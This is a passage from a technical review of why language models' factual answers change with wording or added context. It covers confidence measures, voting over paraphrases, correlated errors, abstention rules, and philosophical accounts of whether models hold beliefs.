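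A method for estimating confidence can also rank answers about equally well in every wording while its confidence in a particular claim changes. Mahaut and colleagues found this in 2024 with eight open models and about eight paraphrases per fact. Ranking quality, measured with a metric similar to AUROC, varied by only 5 to 10 percentage points between sets of paraphrases. Yet for some facts, a probe of the model's internal states gave confidence scores with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 across wordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 means that roughly half the wordings scored near 0 and half near 1. In the same study, agreement among ten sampled replies predicted correct answers little better than chance for most of the models.

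### Putting a neutral sentence before the question

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, keep the question fixed and change the text before it. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The added sentence is on the same topic but should give no hint of the answer.

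They sample 30 replies to the original question and 30 to versions with such sentences. Cross-contextual consistency (C3) is 1 minus a normalised distance between the two distributions of answers. They compared it with agreement across paraphrases, agreement across repeated samples and the model's own stated confidence. These are three of the six tests, averaged over 16 models:

| Method | SimpleQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: AUROC | CommonsenseQA: ECE | MMLU statistics: AUROC | MMLU statistics: ECE |
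|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences (C3) | 0.823 | 0.166 | 0.722 | 0.189 | 0.597 | 0.338 |
| Repeated samples | 0.792 | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.224 | 0.577 | 0.382 |
| Paraphrases | 0.773 | 0.411 | 0.634 | 0.271 | 0.547 | 0.406 |
| Stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.778 | 0.542 | 0.191 | 0.496 | 0.378 |

Both measures are necessary. For example, stated confidence has a calibration error almost as low as that of C3 on CommonsenseQA, but it hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

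C3's largest advantage is in calibration on SimpleQA. Most answers there are wrong, so a score that is lower overall will be better calibrated. A researcher could lower the other scores by rescaling them on questions with known answers, which would improve their calibration without changing the ranking of the answers. The difference in AUROC, 0.823 against 0.792, is therefore a better guide to how much new information C3 provides.

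C3, as defined, also measures only whether answers shift, so a model can score perfectly without settling on one answer. For example, a model that answers "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" half the time, both with and without the extra sentence, gets a perfect score because the two distributions are identical. Anyone using C3 as evidence of knowledge should also check the spread of the answers.

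Paraphrasing did worse than repeated sampling on all six tests, the reverse of what Cox and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by language models sometimes change the question. Differences in study design may explain the rest of the disagreement. Cox and colleagues describe their baseline as six samples of one randomly chosen paraphrase, so a faulty paraphrase would spoil all six replies, rather than just one when each reply comes from a different paraphrase. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the original question. If this explanation is right, paraphrasing does better than repeated sampling only when someone has checked the paraphrases carefully.

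### Related facts and false claims

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after other speakers in the prompt agreed on that name.

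Xu and colleagues asked about related facts, almost eight per question on average, to predict which answers would hold. Their neighbour-consistency score multiplies the share of right answers to the original question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related ones. If the model is always right on the original, and right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time on four related questions, the score is (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^¼, or 0.77. A single related question that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

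They then took only questions that each model had answered correctly every time and compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. The table shows how much accuracy each group lost under pressure from other speakers:

| Model | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

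Questions whose answers are equally consistent under repeated sampling thus differ in how well those answers resist pressure, and knowledge of related facts predicts part of the difference. But the score can be computed only where the right answers to all the related questions are known, and it measures accuracy in a subject more than consistency.

Xu and colleagues derive the score from the same Bayesian rule as the example at the start of this section. They compare a "structured" belief, supported by related facts, with isolated memorisation, and assume that a model that had only memorised isolated facts would rarely answer all the related questions correctly. This assumption seems doubtful for famous people, since a model could memorise many separate facts about someone like Newton. Correct answers to related questions would then be weaker evidence of structure than the derivation implies.

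A model that changes its answer under pressure may still have the knowledge. When every other speaker gave the wrong answer, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 98% to 81% even for the high-scoring group. People who know a fact may also defer when everyone else disagrees. Resisting pressure doesn't show knowledge either, since a model that rarely changes its answers would keep false ones as consistently as true ones.

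A change to the prompt best reveals whether a model knows a fact if it leaves answers to known facts intact but alters answers to unknown ones. Pressure from false claims too often changes answers to known facts, and repeating one prompt often leaves answers to unknown facts unchanged, particularly for models with uniform replies. Checked rewordings and neutral context come closest to meeting both conditions, and neutral context did best in the one direct comparison. Both may work because they change the text around the same request. *Compared to What?* found medical prompts where a change had a larger effect than repeated sampling but no larger than harmless paraphrase, so a test of any new kind of variation should compare it with both.

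### Errors that never change

Farquhar and colleagues say openly that semantic entropy doesn't detect errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned in training. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors in models with up to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all made the same wrong claim. On trivia and science questions, four methods distinguished right answers from the two kinds of error with these ranges of AUROC:

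| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The first result in the last column follows almost entirely from the definition. Answers that all agree have the lowest possible entropy, so no right answer can have lower entropy, and an AUROC above 0.5 can only come from small differences in sampling or grouping. The other rows are more informative. Self-consistent errors were also harder to detect with methods that don't rely on agreement, though a probe could still find many of them.

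On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. This affects how much agreement across rewordings raises the probability that an answer is right. Suppose a small model gets 60 of 100 questions right and makes 10 consistent errors and 30 inconsistent ones. A large model gets 85 right and makes 10 consistent errors and 5 inconsistent ones. If both models answer consistently on 90% of the questions they get right, agreement raises the probability of a right answer from 60% to 84% for the small model, but only from 85% to 88% for the large one.

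Tan and colleagues repeated a single wording, so rewording might have exposed some of these errors. But if an error persists across every rewording and every neutral sentence, the model's replies are as consistent as they would be if it knew the answer. A score based only on how much the replies vary cannot distinguish the two cases, even with more samples or a stricter threshold.

Detecting such an error takes evidence from another source, such as a second model. Llama-3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong. If Llama gave the same answer as Qwen on 80% of the questions that Qwen knew, agreement between the two would have a likelihood ratio of about 8. But models learn from much of the same text, so they can share errors. In the statistics questions from MMLU, Wu and colleagues found a cluster where the 16 models had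 low average accuracy and high average consistency. To detect shared errors, a researcher has to check the claim against a reliable source.

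## Combining answers to several rewordings

When a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, a program can try to settle on one answer by asking the question in several wordings and combining the results. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital under four wordings and Sydney under a fifth, the combined answer is Canberra, even for a user who typed the fifth.

### Voting and weighting

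The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write the rewordings and check that they all ask the same question.
2. Have the model answer each wording separately, without seeing the others.
3. Group the answers by meaning. In *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model took the answers one at a time and added each to a group if it matched any answer already there. *PoTRE* (2026), which combined repeated answers to one prompt, instead showed a model all the answers and asked for the most common one.
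4. Return the answer of the largest group, or of the group with the highest total confidence, or abstain if no group has enough support.

Step 3 can fail when some answers are more specific than others. "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998" contradict each other, but both match "1998", so all three could end up in one group.

Voting and weighting by confidence can give different results. Suppose three replies name Sydney with confidences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and two name Canberra with 0.9 and 0.8. Sydney wins the vote by three to two, but Canberra wins on total confidence by 1.7 to 1.3. Weighting is an improvement only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Either way, weighting makes ties rare, whereas plain voting can only break them at random, as *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation* (2025) points out.

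### Averaging probabilities

If the model's probabilities are visible, a program can average them instead of counting replies. Jiang did this for facts in the early work on BERT, using the average log probability over K prompts:

s(y) = (1/K) × Σ log P(y | prompt i).

The answer with the highest score wins. This is the same as ranking answers by the geometric mean of their probabilities, so one very low probability can sink an answer:

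| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Votes | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Sydney | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Canberra has the most votes and the highest ordinary mean, but Sydney has the highest geometric mean. The geometric mean did better in Jiang's tests, perhaps because it rules out answers that any one prompt makes very unlikely. However, this also means a single faulty rewording can rule out the right answer.

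These are Jiang's results, in per cent, for prompts found automatically in Wikipedia together with the original template:

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single prompt | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Average of the best three | 35.9 | 40.6 |
| Average of the best five | 35.1 | 38.4 |
| Learned weights | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| At least one prompt right | 52.6 | 56.1 |

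For BERT-large, most of the gain came from finding a better prompt, and averaging five prompts was worse than using the best one alone. Learned weights did best, but learning them required other facts of the same type with known answers, which are rarely available for an arbitrary question. The weights also tended to favour one prompt, such as "x who converted to y", which got 62% of the weight for a person's religion. That prompt is not a true paraphrase of "x is affiliated with the y religion", so the experiment is stronger evidence that varied prompts help than that equivalent ones do.

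### When the majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives five independent replies, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68%.

Voting makes the answer a model gives most often even more likely to be the final one. If each reply has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

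When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives this explanation for why voting works in mathematics, where there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few to get it right. If each reply has a 40% chance of being right and a 20% chance of giving each of three wrong answers, a vote among five replies picks the right answer 51% of the time. The benefit disappears when the errors cluster on one natural mistake, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital.

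An average accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee that voting will help either. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. With five votes, its accuracy rises to 99% on the first half but drops to 16% on the second, so the average falls to 58%.

Experiments with voting, most of which repeat one wording, have had mixed results. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), voting helped 18 of 20 models, all with an average accuracy above 49%. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting hurt performance on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond problems for one family of small models and on 65.7% for another. Deciding whether to use the vote based on how well the answers agreed changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

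### Correlated errors

Five rewordings of a question go to the same model, so their answers are not independent. If the average correlation between the grades of two answers is r, then n answers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many answers the program collects, the total never exceeds 1/r, which here is 2. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts this into accuracy. If each answer is right 60% of the time, a vote among ten independent answers is right about 74% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 the figure is about 61%.

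The correlation can arise just because some questions are harder than others. In the example where voting lowered accuracy from 60% to 58%, r is 0.375, although the replies to any one question were independent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, with two possible answers, correlation only slows a vote's convergence on the correct answer, unless some shared cause pushes the voters below 50% accuracy. On questions where that happens, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

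Faghih and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of r for rewordings. GPT-4.1's correctness varied with the wording for only about 24% of SimpleQA questions. Given its average accuracy of 37.4% and about nine wordings per question, r must be at least 0.7. No number of rewordings would then give more information than about 1.4 independent answers, which fits the finding that the majority grade was hardly more accurate than the original one. Choosing the most common answer instead of the most common grade could do somewhat better. If two of five replies name Canberra and the others name Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, Canberra is the most common answer even though most of the replies are incorrect.

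Using different models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Part of the correlation may come from the answer key, which was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. Where the people were nearly evenly split, models that all chose the minority answer were marked wrong even though they were not clearly wrong.

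*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) tries to correct for errors that prompts share. When GPT-J answered five prompts that differed in their worked examples, an unweighted vote scored 2.2 points above the average prompt on one task and 2 points below it on another. The prompts' errors overlapped 69% more than independent errors would. The paper instead weights the votes by estimating, from the pattern of agreement and without an answer key, how accurate each prompt is and which prompts err together. This beat unweighted voting by up to 8.7 points. But the full method, which also rewrites each task as an open question, helped less with factual recall than with tasks where the prompt contained the necessary information.

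### Resampling one wording or using several

Resampling one wording, often called self-consistency, and voting over rewordings remove different kinds of error. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, separate the two for robots, whose actions are numbers that a program can average. If a program averages K actions with equal random variation, then

expected squared error = (average bias of the wordings)² + random variance / K.

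Resampling shrinks only the second term. Using several wordings also averages their biases, which helps if one pushes the action too far left and another too far right, but not if they all push it the same way.

The robot model had learned each task from a single fixed instruction. It succeeded 85.6% of the time with that instruction and 47.6% with a rewording. Sampling four actions for one rewording and choosing the most central one raised success to 58.0%. Choosing the most central action from three rewordings gave 53.2%, too close to 47.6% to rule out chance. People who checked the rewordings found that about a third changed the task, but success fell by a similar amount on the others. Language models are trained on far more varied text, so rewordings of a question are less likely to share such a large bias. But if every rewording contains the phrase that leads a model to answer Sydney,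 averaging over them won't remove the error.

### Several wordings in one prompt

A program can also put all the rewordings into one prompt and ask for a single answer. The model can then use one wording to interpret another, which separate answers don't allow. Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, tested this by adding five equivalent questions to the one they wanted answered. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on a set of open questions graded by people and on PopQA-TP, a set of reworded questions about people and things:

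| Model | Open questions, alone | With five others | PopQA-TP, alone | With five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 78.5 | 81.1 | 16.7 | 20.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 77.7 | 84.4 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 68.8 | 71.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Smaug-72B | 83.6 | 72.3 | 13.9 | 18.4 |

Seven of the eight comparisons favour the extra wordings. The large loss for Smaug has no clear explanation.

On PopQA-TP, Lauriola and colleagues also counted how many of five test wordings of each question a model answered correctly. For Mixtral, the method reduced the number of questions with mixed results from 868 to 263 out of 5,518. Questions with all five wordings right rose from 621 to 1,059, but questions with all five wrong also rose, from 4,029 to 4,196. Some of the added consistency comes from the test design, because all five wordings came with the same five extra questions, which made the prompts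 largely identical.

The extra questions can be retrieved from a database or written by the model. On 500 questions, Mixtral scored 73.5% without extra questions, 79.3% with similar ones retrieved from a database of 38 million, and 78.0% with ones it had written itself. It scored 75.3% when it wrote and used the rewordings in a single step. The retrieved questions sometimes added information. For "Is it dangerous to eat expired yogurt?", one retrieved question was "How long after the expiration date is yogurt safe?", which suggests that yogurt stays safe for a while after that date.

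In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola count every question that a model answers correctly in some but not all of nine wordings as room for improvement. This overestimates the possible improvement because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses.

A related approach trains a model to restate each question, reword it and check that the answer stays the same. Choi (2025) trained Llama-3.1 8B this way in *RoParQ*. The model became more consistent on mathematics, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. On general knowledge, both consistency and accuracy improved.

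### More answers or better answers

Faghih and colleagues tested the single-step method on SimpleQA. Their prompt told the model to write several paraphrases, use them to understand the question, and give one final answer. It also told the model to say so if it didn't know. These are the results in per cent, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

| Model | Right: before, after | Wrong: before, after | Right among attempted, before | After |
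|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2, 12.3 | 39.5, 68.2 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4, 41.8 | 50.0, 50.2 | 44 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9, 18.4 | 25.5, 18.9 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0, 5.8 | 39.2, 54.0 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0, 2.0 | 3.7, 10.8 | 21 | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5, 1.1 | 2.4, 21.8 | 17 | 5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7, 4.0 | 48.3, 76.3 | 5 | 5 |

Correct answers rose in six of the seven models, and Faghih and colleagues conclude that self-paraphrasing helps a model recover knowledge it already has. For most of the models, a simpler explanation is that they abstained less. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7, so only about one in ten of its additional answers was right. Qwen-2.5 gained about 32 wrong answers for every right one. A prompt that only encouraged guessing would be a useful control, since it might have had the same effect.

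The method worked best on GPT-4.1, which gave 2.4 points more right answers and almost no more wrong ones. GPT-4o was the only model that gave fewer right answers, but its wrong answers fell by more, so the answers it did give were more accurate. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Abstaining when answers disagree

A program can also use disagreement to decide when not to answer. Yang and Chen (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, asked closed models several rephrased questions and used the similarity of the answers to estimate uncertainty, which requires no access to probabilities. The program then needs a threshold. The next table returns to the model that is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the rest, with two possible answers and five replies:

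| Rule | Questions answered | Right among those answered | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 100% | 60% | 60 |
| Follow the majority | 100% | 58% | 58 |
| Answer if at least four agree | 74% | 64% | 47 |
| Answer only if all five agree | 38% | 78% | 30 |

Stricter agreement rules make the answers given more reliable but withhold many right ones. Even when all the answers must agree, 22% of those given are wrong, nearly all of them on questions where the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. Kohli's panel of nine models shows the same limit in practice. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas they would almost never have been wrong if their errors had been independent.

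A program can abstain from only part of an answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of withholding an uncertain date while returning a supported location. If rewordings produce three different days in October 1998, a program could similarly return only the month and year.

### Cost compared with other methods

Suppose a program uses the original question and four rewordings. Checking each rewording separately and grouping the answers in one step, it needs these requests:

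| Method | Requests to a model | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five wordings, answered separately | 11: one to write the rewordings, four checks, five answers, one to group them | Chance variation and some effects of wording |
| Five samples of one wording | 6: five answers, one to group them | Chance variation |
| All wordings in one prompt | 1 or 2, with longer text | Misread questions |
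| Longer reasoning | 1, with a much longer reply | Failed recall and mistakes in working |
| Retrieval | 1, plus a search | Missing or wrong information |

Running the requests together offers limited savings. For one of the robot models, Li and colleagues found that processing four wordings as a batch took 2.98 times the computing resources needed for one.

Resampling soon brings little further gain. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 16 samples gave 97% of the accuracy reached with a much larger number on GSM8K, though the harder MATH problems needed 64. For factual claims, *Global-Liar* (2024) found that asking five times hardly helped except at high temperatures, where single answers were unreliable. *Aviary* (2024) reports a much larger gain, about 20 percentage points, for agents that used tools to answer biology questions. But it discarded failed and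 unsure runs before the vote, which may account for part of the gain.

Calderon and colleagues found that longer reasoning can recover facts that a model has stored but fails to recall. However, it didn't consistently reduce the effect of wording on SimpleQA, and it can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore separately counts the errors that extra reasoning corrects after a vote and the errors it introduces.

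Retrieval has the strongest case for obscure facts because it brings in information the model may not have. In tests by Hagström and colleagues, it also made Atlas right under every wording more often. Lauriola and colleagues found a smaller gain from Wikipedia paragraphs than from similar questions alone, and the largest gain from similar questions with their stored answers. None of these studies compares all the methods at equal cost. A search is probably the better use of the first extra request when a reliable source exists, and rewordings are more useful when the question is easy to misread.

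### Steadier errors

Voting can also make two users more likely to get the same answer. Suppose a model names Canberra under 80% of possible wordings and Sydney under the rest. Two users who each ask once, in wordings chosen at random, will get different answers 32% of the time. If a program gives each user the majority answer from five random wordings, their answers will differ only 11% of the time, and 94% of users will get Canberra. If the model is split 55% to 45%, voting reduces disagreement only from 49.5% to 48%.

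Now suppose 80% of wordings lead to the wrong answer, Sydney. Disagreement again falls from 32% to 11%, but the share of users who get the right answer falls from 20% to 6%. With 25 wordings, that share falls below 0.1%.

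## What instability says about stored belief

A vote over rewordings produces a single answer whether or not the model held one. A stored belief would be an internal state that encodes one answer and drives the model's replies however the question is asked. If a model answers "Canberra" to one question about Australia's capital and "Sydney" to another, whether the change is evidence against such a belief depends on what caused it.

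### Four causes of a flip

| Cause | How the model comes to say "Sydney" | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | It associates both cities with Australia, and the wording tips the balance | Repeated replies scatter, even under the wording that produced "Canberra" |
| Failed retrieval | It has stored Canberra, but this wording doesn't bring it up | Some wordings give "Canberra" almost every time, others almost never |
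| Format override | It has retrieved Canberra but prefers option A, where Sydney happens to be | The error stays with the letter when the cities change places |
| Different question | The rewording asks for Australia's "chief city", which it takes to mean the largest | Each answer is steady, and right for its own reading |

A different test separates most of the pairs:

| Pair of causes | Test | Result that tells them apart |
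|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored or failed retrieval | Sample new replies to the wording that gave "Canberra" | Scattered cities, or Canberra nearly every time |
| Nothing stored or format override | Ask for the city in free text | Scattered cities, or Canberra |
| Nothing stored or different question | Add "the seat of the national government" to both wordings | Still scattered, or Canberra both times |
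| Failed retrieval or format override | Swap the cities in the list | Sydney at its new letter, or whatever is now at A |
| Failed retrieval or different question | Have the model restate the question before answering | A question about the capital, or one about the largest city |
| Format override or different question | Swap the cities in the list | Whatever is now at A, or Sydney at its new letter |

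These tests can mislead. Mentioning the seat of government clears up an ambiguity, but it may also help the model retrieve the answer. And a model with nothing stored may follow a default rule instead of making varied guesses. If it always names the largest city, it will be right about France under every wording and wrong about Australia, Turkey and Canada, so the test needs to include countries whose capital is not their largest city.

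Causes of instability can also combine. Song and colleagues measured a tendency to answer "no" when knowledge is missing. This tendency requires both the gap in knowledge and a question format that favours one reply.

### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and their accounts differ in how many flips a belief can survive.

Dispositional accounts identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002), these include tendencies to act, think and have certain experiences. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital will say so, expect to find the embassies there, and feel surprised to hear that parliament sits in Sydney. These tendencies hold only other things being equal, so a few exceptions don't cancel the belief. In more mixed cases, neither attributing the belief nor denying it is quite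 right. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) gives the example of someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they weren't.

On this account, a model that answers "Canberra" to nine in ten wordings of the question comes close to believing it, at least in its verbal behavior, and one that gives that answer to half of them is somewhere between believing it and not. But stable answers alone cannot complete the pattern that makes up belief, because part of that pattern is experience, which a model that feels nothing would lack.

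On interpretationist accounts, associated with Daniel Dennett, whether a system has a belief depends on whether attributing that belief helps to predict its behaviour. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) quotes Dennett's argument that whatever technical name scientists give to a raccoon's inner state, they will predict its behaviour with the same logic they use for beliefs, so they may as well call it a belief. On this view, a belief therefore needs to be only stable enough for the predictions to work.

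Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into a test. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case they asked 16 questions. Three asked how probable something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 replies. For decisions,

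logit P(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are specific to each question.

If one belief drives all the replies, an estimate of z from some of them should predict the others. For the most capable models, this estimate ordered pairs of unseen replies correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its predictions were much worse for weaker models. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

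Each question has its own tipping point, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. A nearly undecided model can therefore change its answer without changing its belief, as in Huang's formula for yes/no questions. Smolin and Wilder found different tipping points for questions that should have shared one. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the decision was described as a bet, but this effect mostly disappeared in the strongest models.

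However, all 16 questions came with the same description of the case, which contained the evidence. The experiment therefore shows that strong models apply one judgment across many forms of reply, but not that they retrieve a stored fact under new wordings.

Representational accounts locate belief inside the system. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel describes them as holding that a person believes something when the right kind of content plays the right kind of causal role in their thinking. He objects that this assumes too much about how minds are built. The blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) makes a similar objection by imagining aliens who act and feel almost as people do but have a very different inner architecture. It seems wrong to say that these aliens have no beliefs.

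Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. "Robust" means insensitive to minor changes in the circumstances, and a rewording seems to be such a change. But Yetman doesn't claim that each condition is necessary, so unstable answers don't prove that a representation is missing.

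Robust behaviour can also be wrong. In Yetman's example, someone who always lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map, but reliably gets lost. A model could likewise represent Canberra correctly and still always answer wrongly in one question format. Yetman takes no position on whether such representations are beliefs.

These are rough verdicts on whether the model believes that Canberra is the capital:

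| Cause of the flip | Dispositional | Interpretationist | Representational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | No | No | No |
| Failed retrieval | In between | Yes, if it predicts most replies | Yes, if the stored state drives the replies that succeed |
| Format override | Mostly, if few formats do this | Yes, together with a predictable bias | Yes, if the state normally drives the reply |
| Different question | The flip is no evidence against it | The same | The same |

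### Uniformity and use

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out conditions for belief representation specifically for language models. They look for beliefs in a model's internal states because researchers can read and alter everything inside it. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate bets, but this method doesn't work on a model because it cannot receive the money.

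Their four conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the beliefs a probe extracts from the model should mostly be true on subjects the model can be expected to know. Coherence requires that the extracted beliefs be logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased.

This kind of coherence concerns the internal state, so a model can change its reply without necessarily violating it. The representation may be coherent even if the model doesn't use it.

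Coherence also isn't enough to identify a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a state tracking what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one tracking truth. If most Westerners thought Sydney was Australia's capital, such a state would favour Sydney under every wording.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. A probe trained on statements about numbers should also work on statements about cities, which it wouldn't if truth lay in opposite directions for the two subjects. This matters because researchers need to read beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know, where they can't train a new probe. Herrmann and Levinstein call the condition pragmatic and acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require it, and a model without uniformity might still track the truth piecemeal. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite weak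 evidence against uniformity, since truth seemed to have different directions in affirmative and negated statements about cities.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it chooses its output. In one example, it is raining and the model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend the newspaper instead of the umbrella.

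The same idea gives a strict test for a stored answer. Altering the model's internal state for Australia's capital should change its free-text answer, its choice from a list and its true/false judgment together. If only one of them changes, the state affects only that format. A representation can meet the uniformity condition and still fail this test. In steering experiments by Ying and colleagues, the direction that best detected falsehoods of every kind had little effect on the answers.

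### An early measurement

Hase and colleagues used paraphrase consistency as one measure of how far models have beliefs. They trained small models, with roughly 100 million parameters, to answer questions from two collections of facts. These are the results, in per cent:

| Collection | All questions | Main wording answered correctly | Main wording answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 69.5 | 91.8 | 61.4 |
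| Wikidata5m | 25.8 | 37.2 | 24.6 |

They concluded that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. The low figures for Wikidata5m overstate the problem, though, because some of its questions have several right answers. One asks which award the chemist Mary Good received, and both a medal and a place in a hall of fame are correct.

Hase and colleagues also changed the models' answers, which is a rough test of whether several wordings draw on one stored record. After further training on a single question, the models gave the same new answer to its paraphrases 94% of the time on zsRE and 69% on Wikidata5m. But the training also changed their answers to about 25% of randomly chosen other questions on zsRE and 41% on Wikidata5m. On Wikidata5m, it changed 59% of the answers to a different question about the same person. Because the training affected so many answers, it may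 have spread the new answer to any similar question, whether or not the wordings shared a record.

### Unstable answers in surveys

People also give unstable answers. In the late 1950s, American researchers began asking the same people the same policy questions roughly every two years. Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that on a typical question only about 65% of people took the same side twice, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If a share s of people never change sides and the rest answer at random, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65, so s is 30%.

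Converse also found that answers from the first interview predicted those from the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the older answers should have been worse predictors. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing, the data almost perfectly fitted a model in which one group had fixed opinions and the other answered at random. The other questions fitted less well. Converse concluded that large parts of the public have no meaningful beliefs on such issues. Political scientists call such people's answers non-attitudes.

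One objection is that the questions were too vague. Converse replied that people with a special interest in an issue answered the same questions much more consistently.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) propose that most people hold considerations on both sides of an issue and answer a survey question by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Recent thoughts are more likely to come to mind. In their example, a teacher strongly favoured more government spending because schools needed money, and a month later wanted cuts because government was too big. They reject both the idea that such unstable answers are meaningless and the idea that a fixed "true attitude" lies behind them.

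Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour one side, and each answer depends on a single consideration drawn at random. Two answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, close to Converse's 65%. The person in this example leans towards one side but has no fixed opinion. The mix also stays the same over time, which would explain why older answers predicted as well as newer ones.

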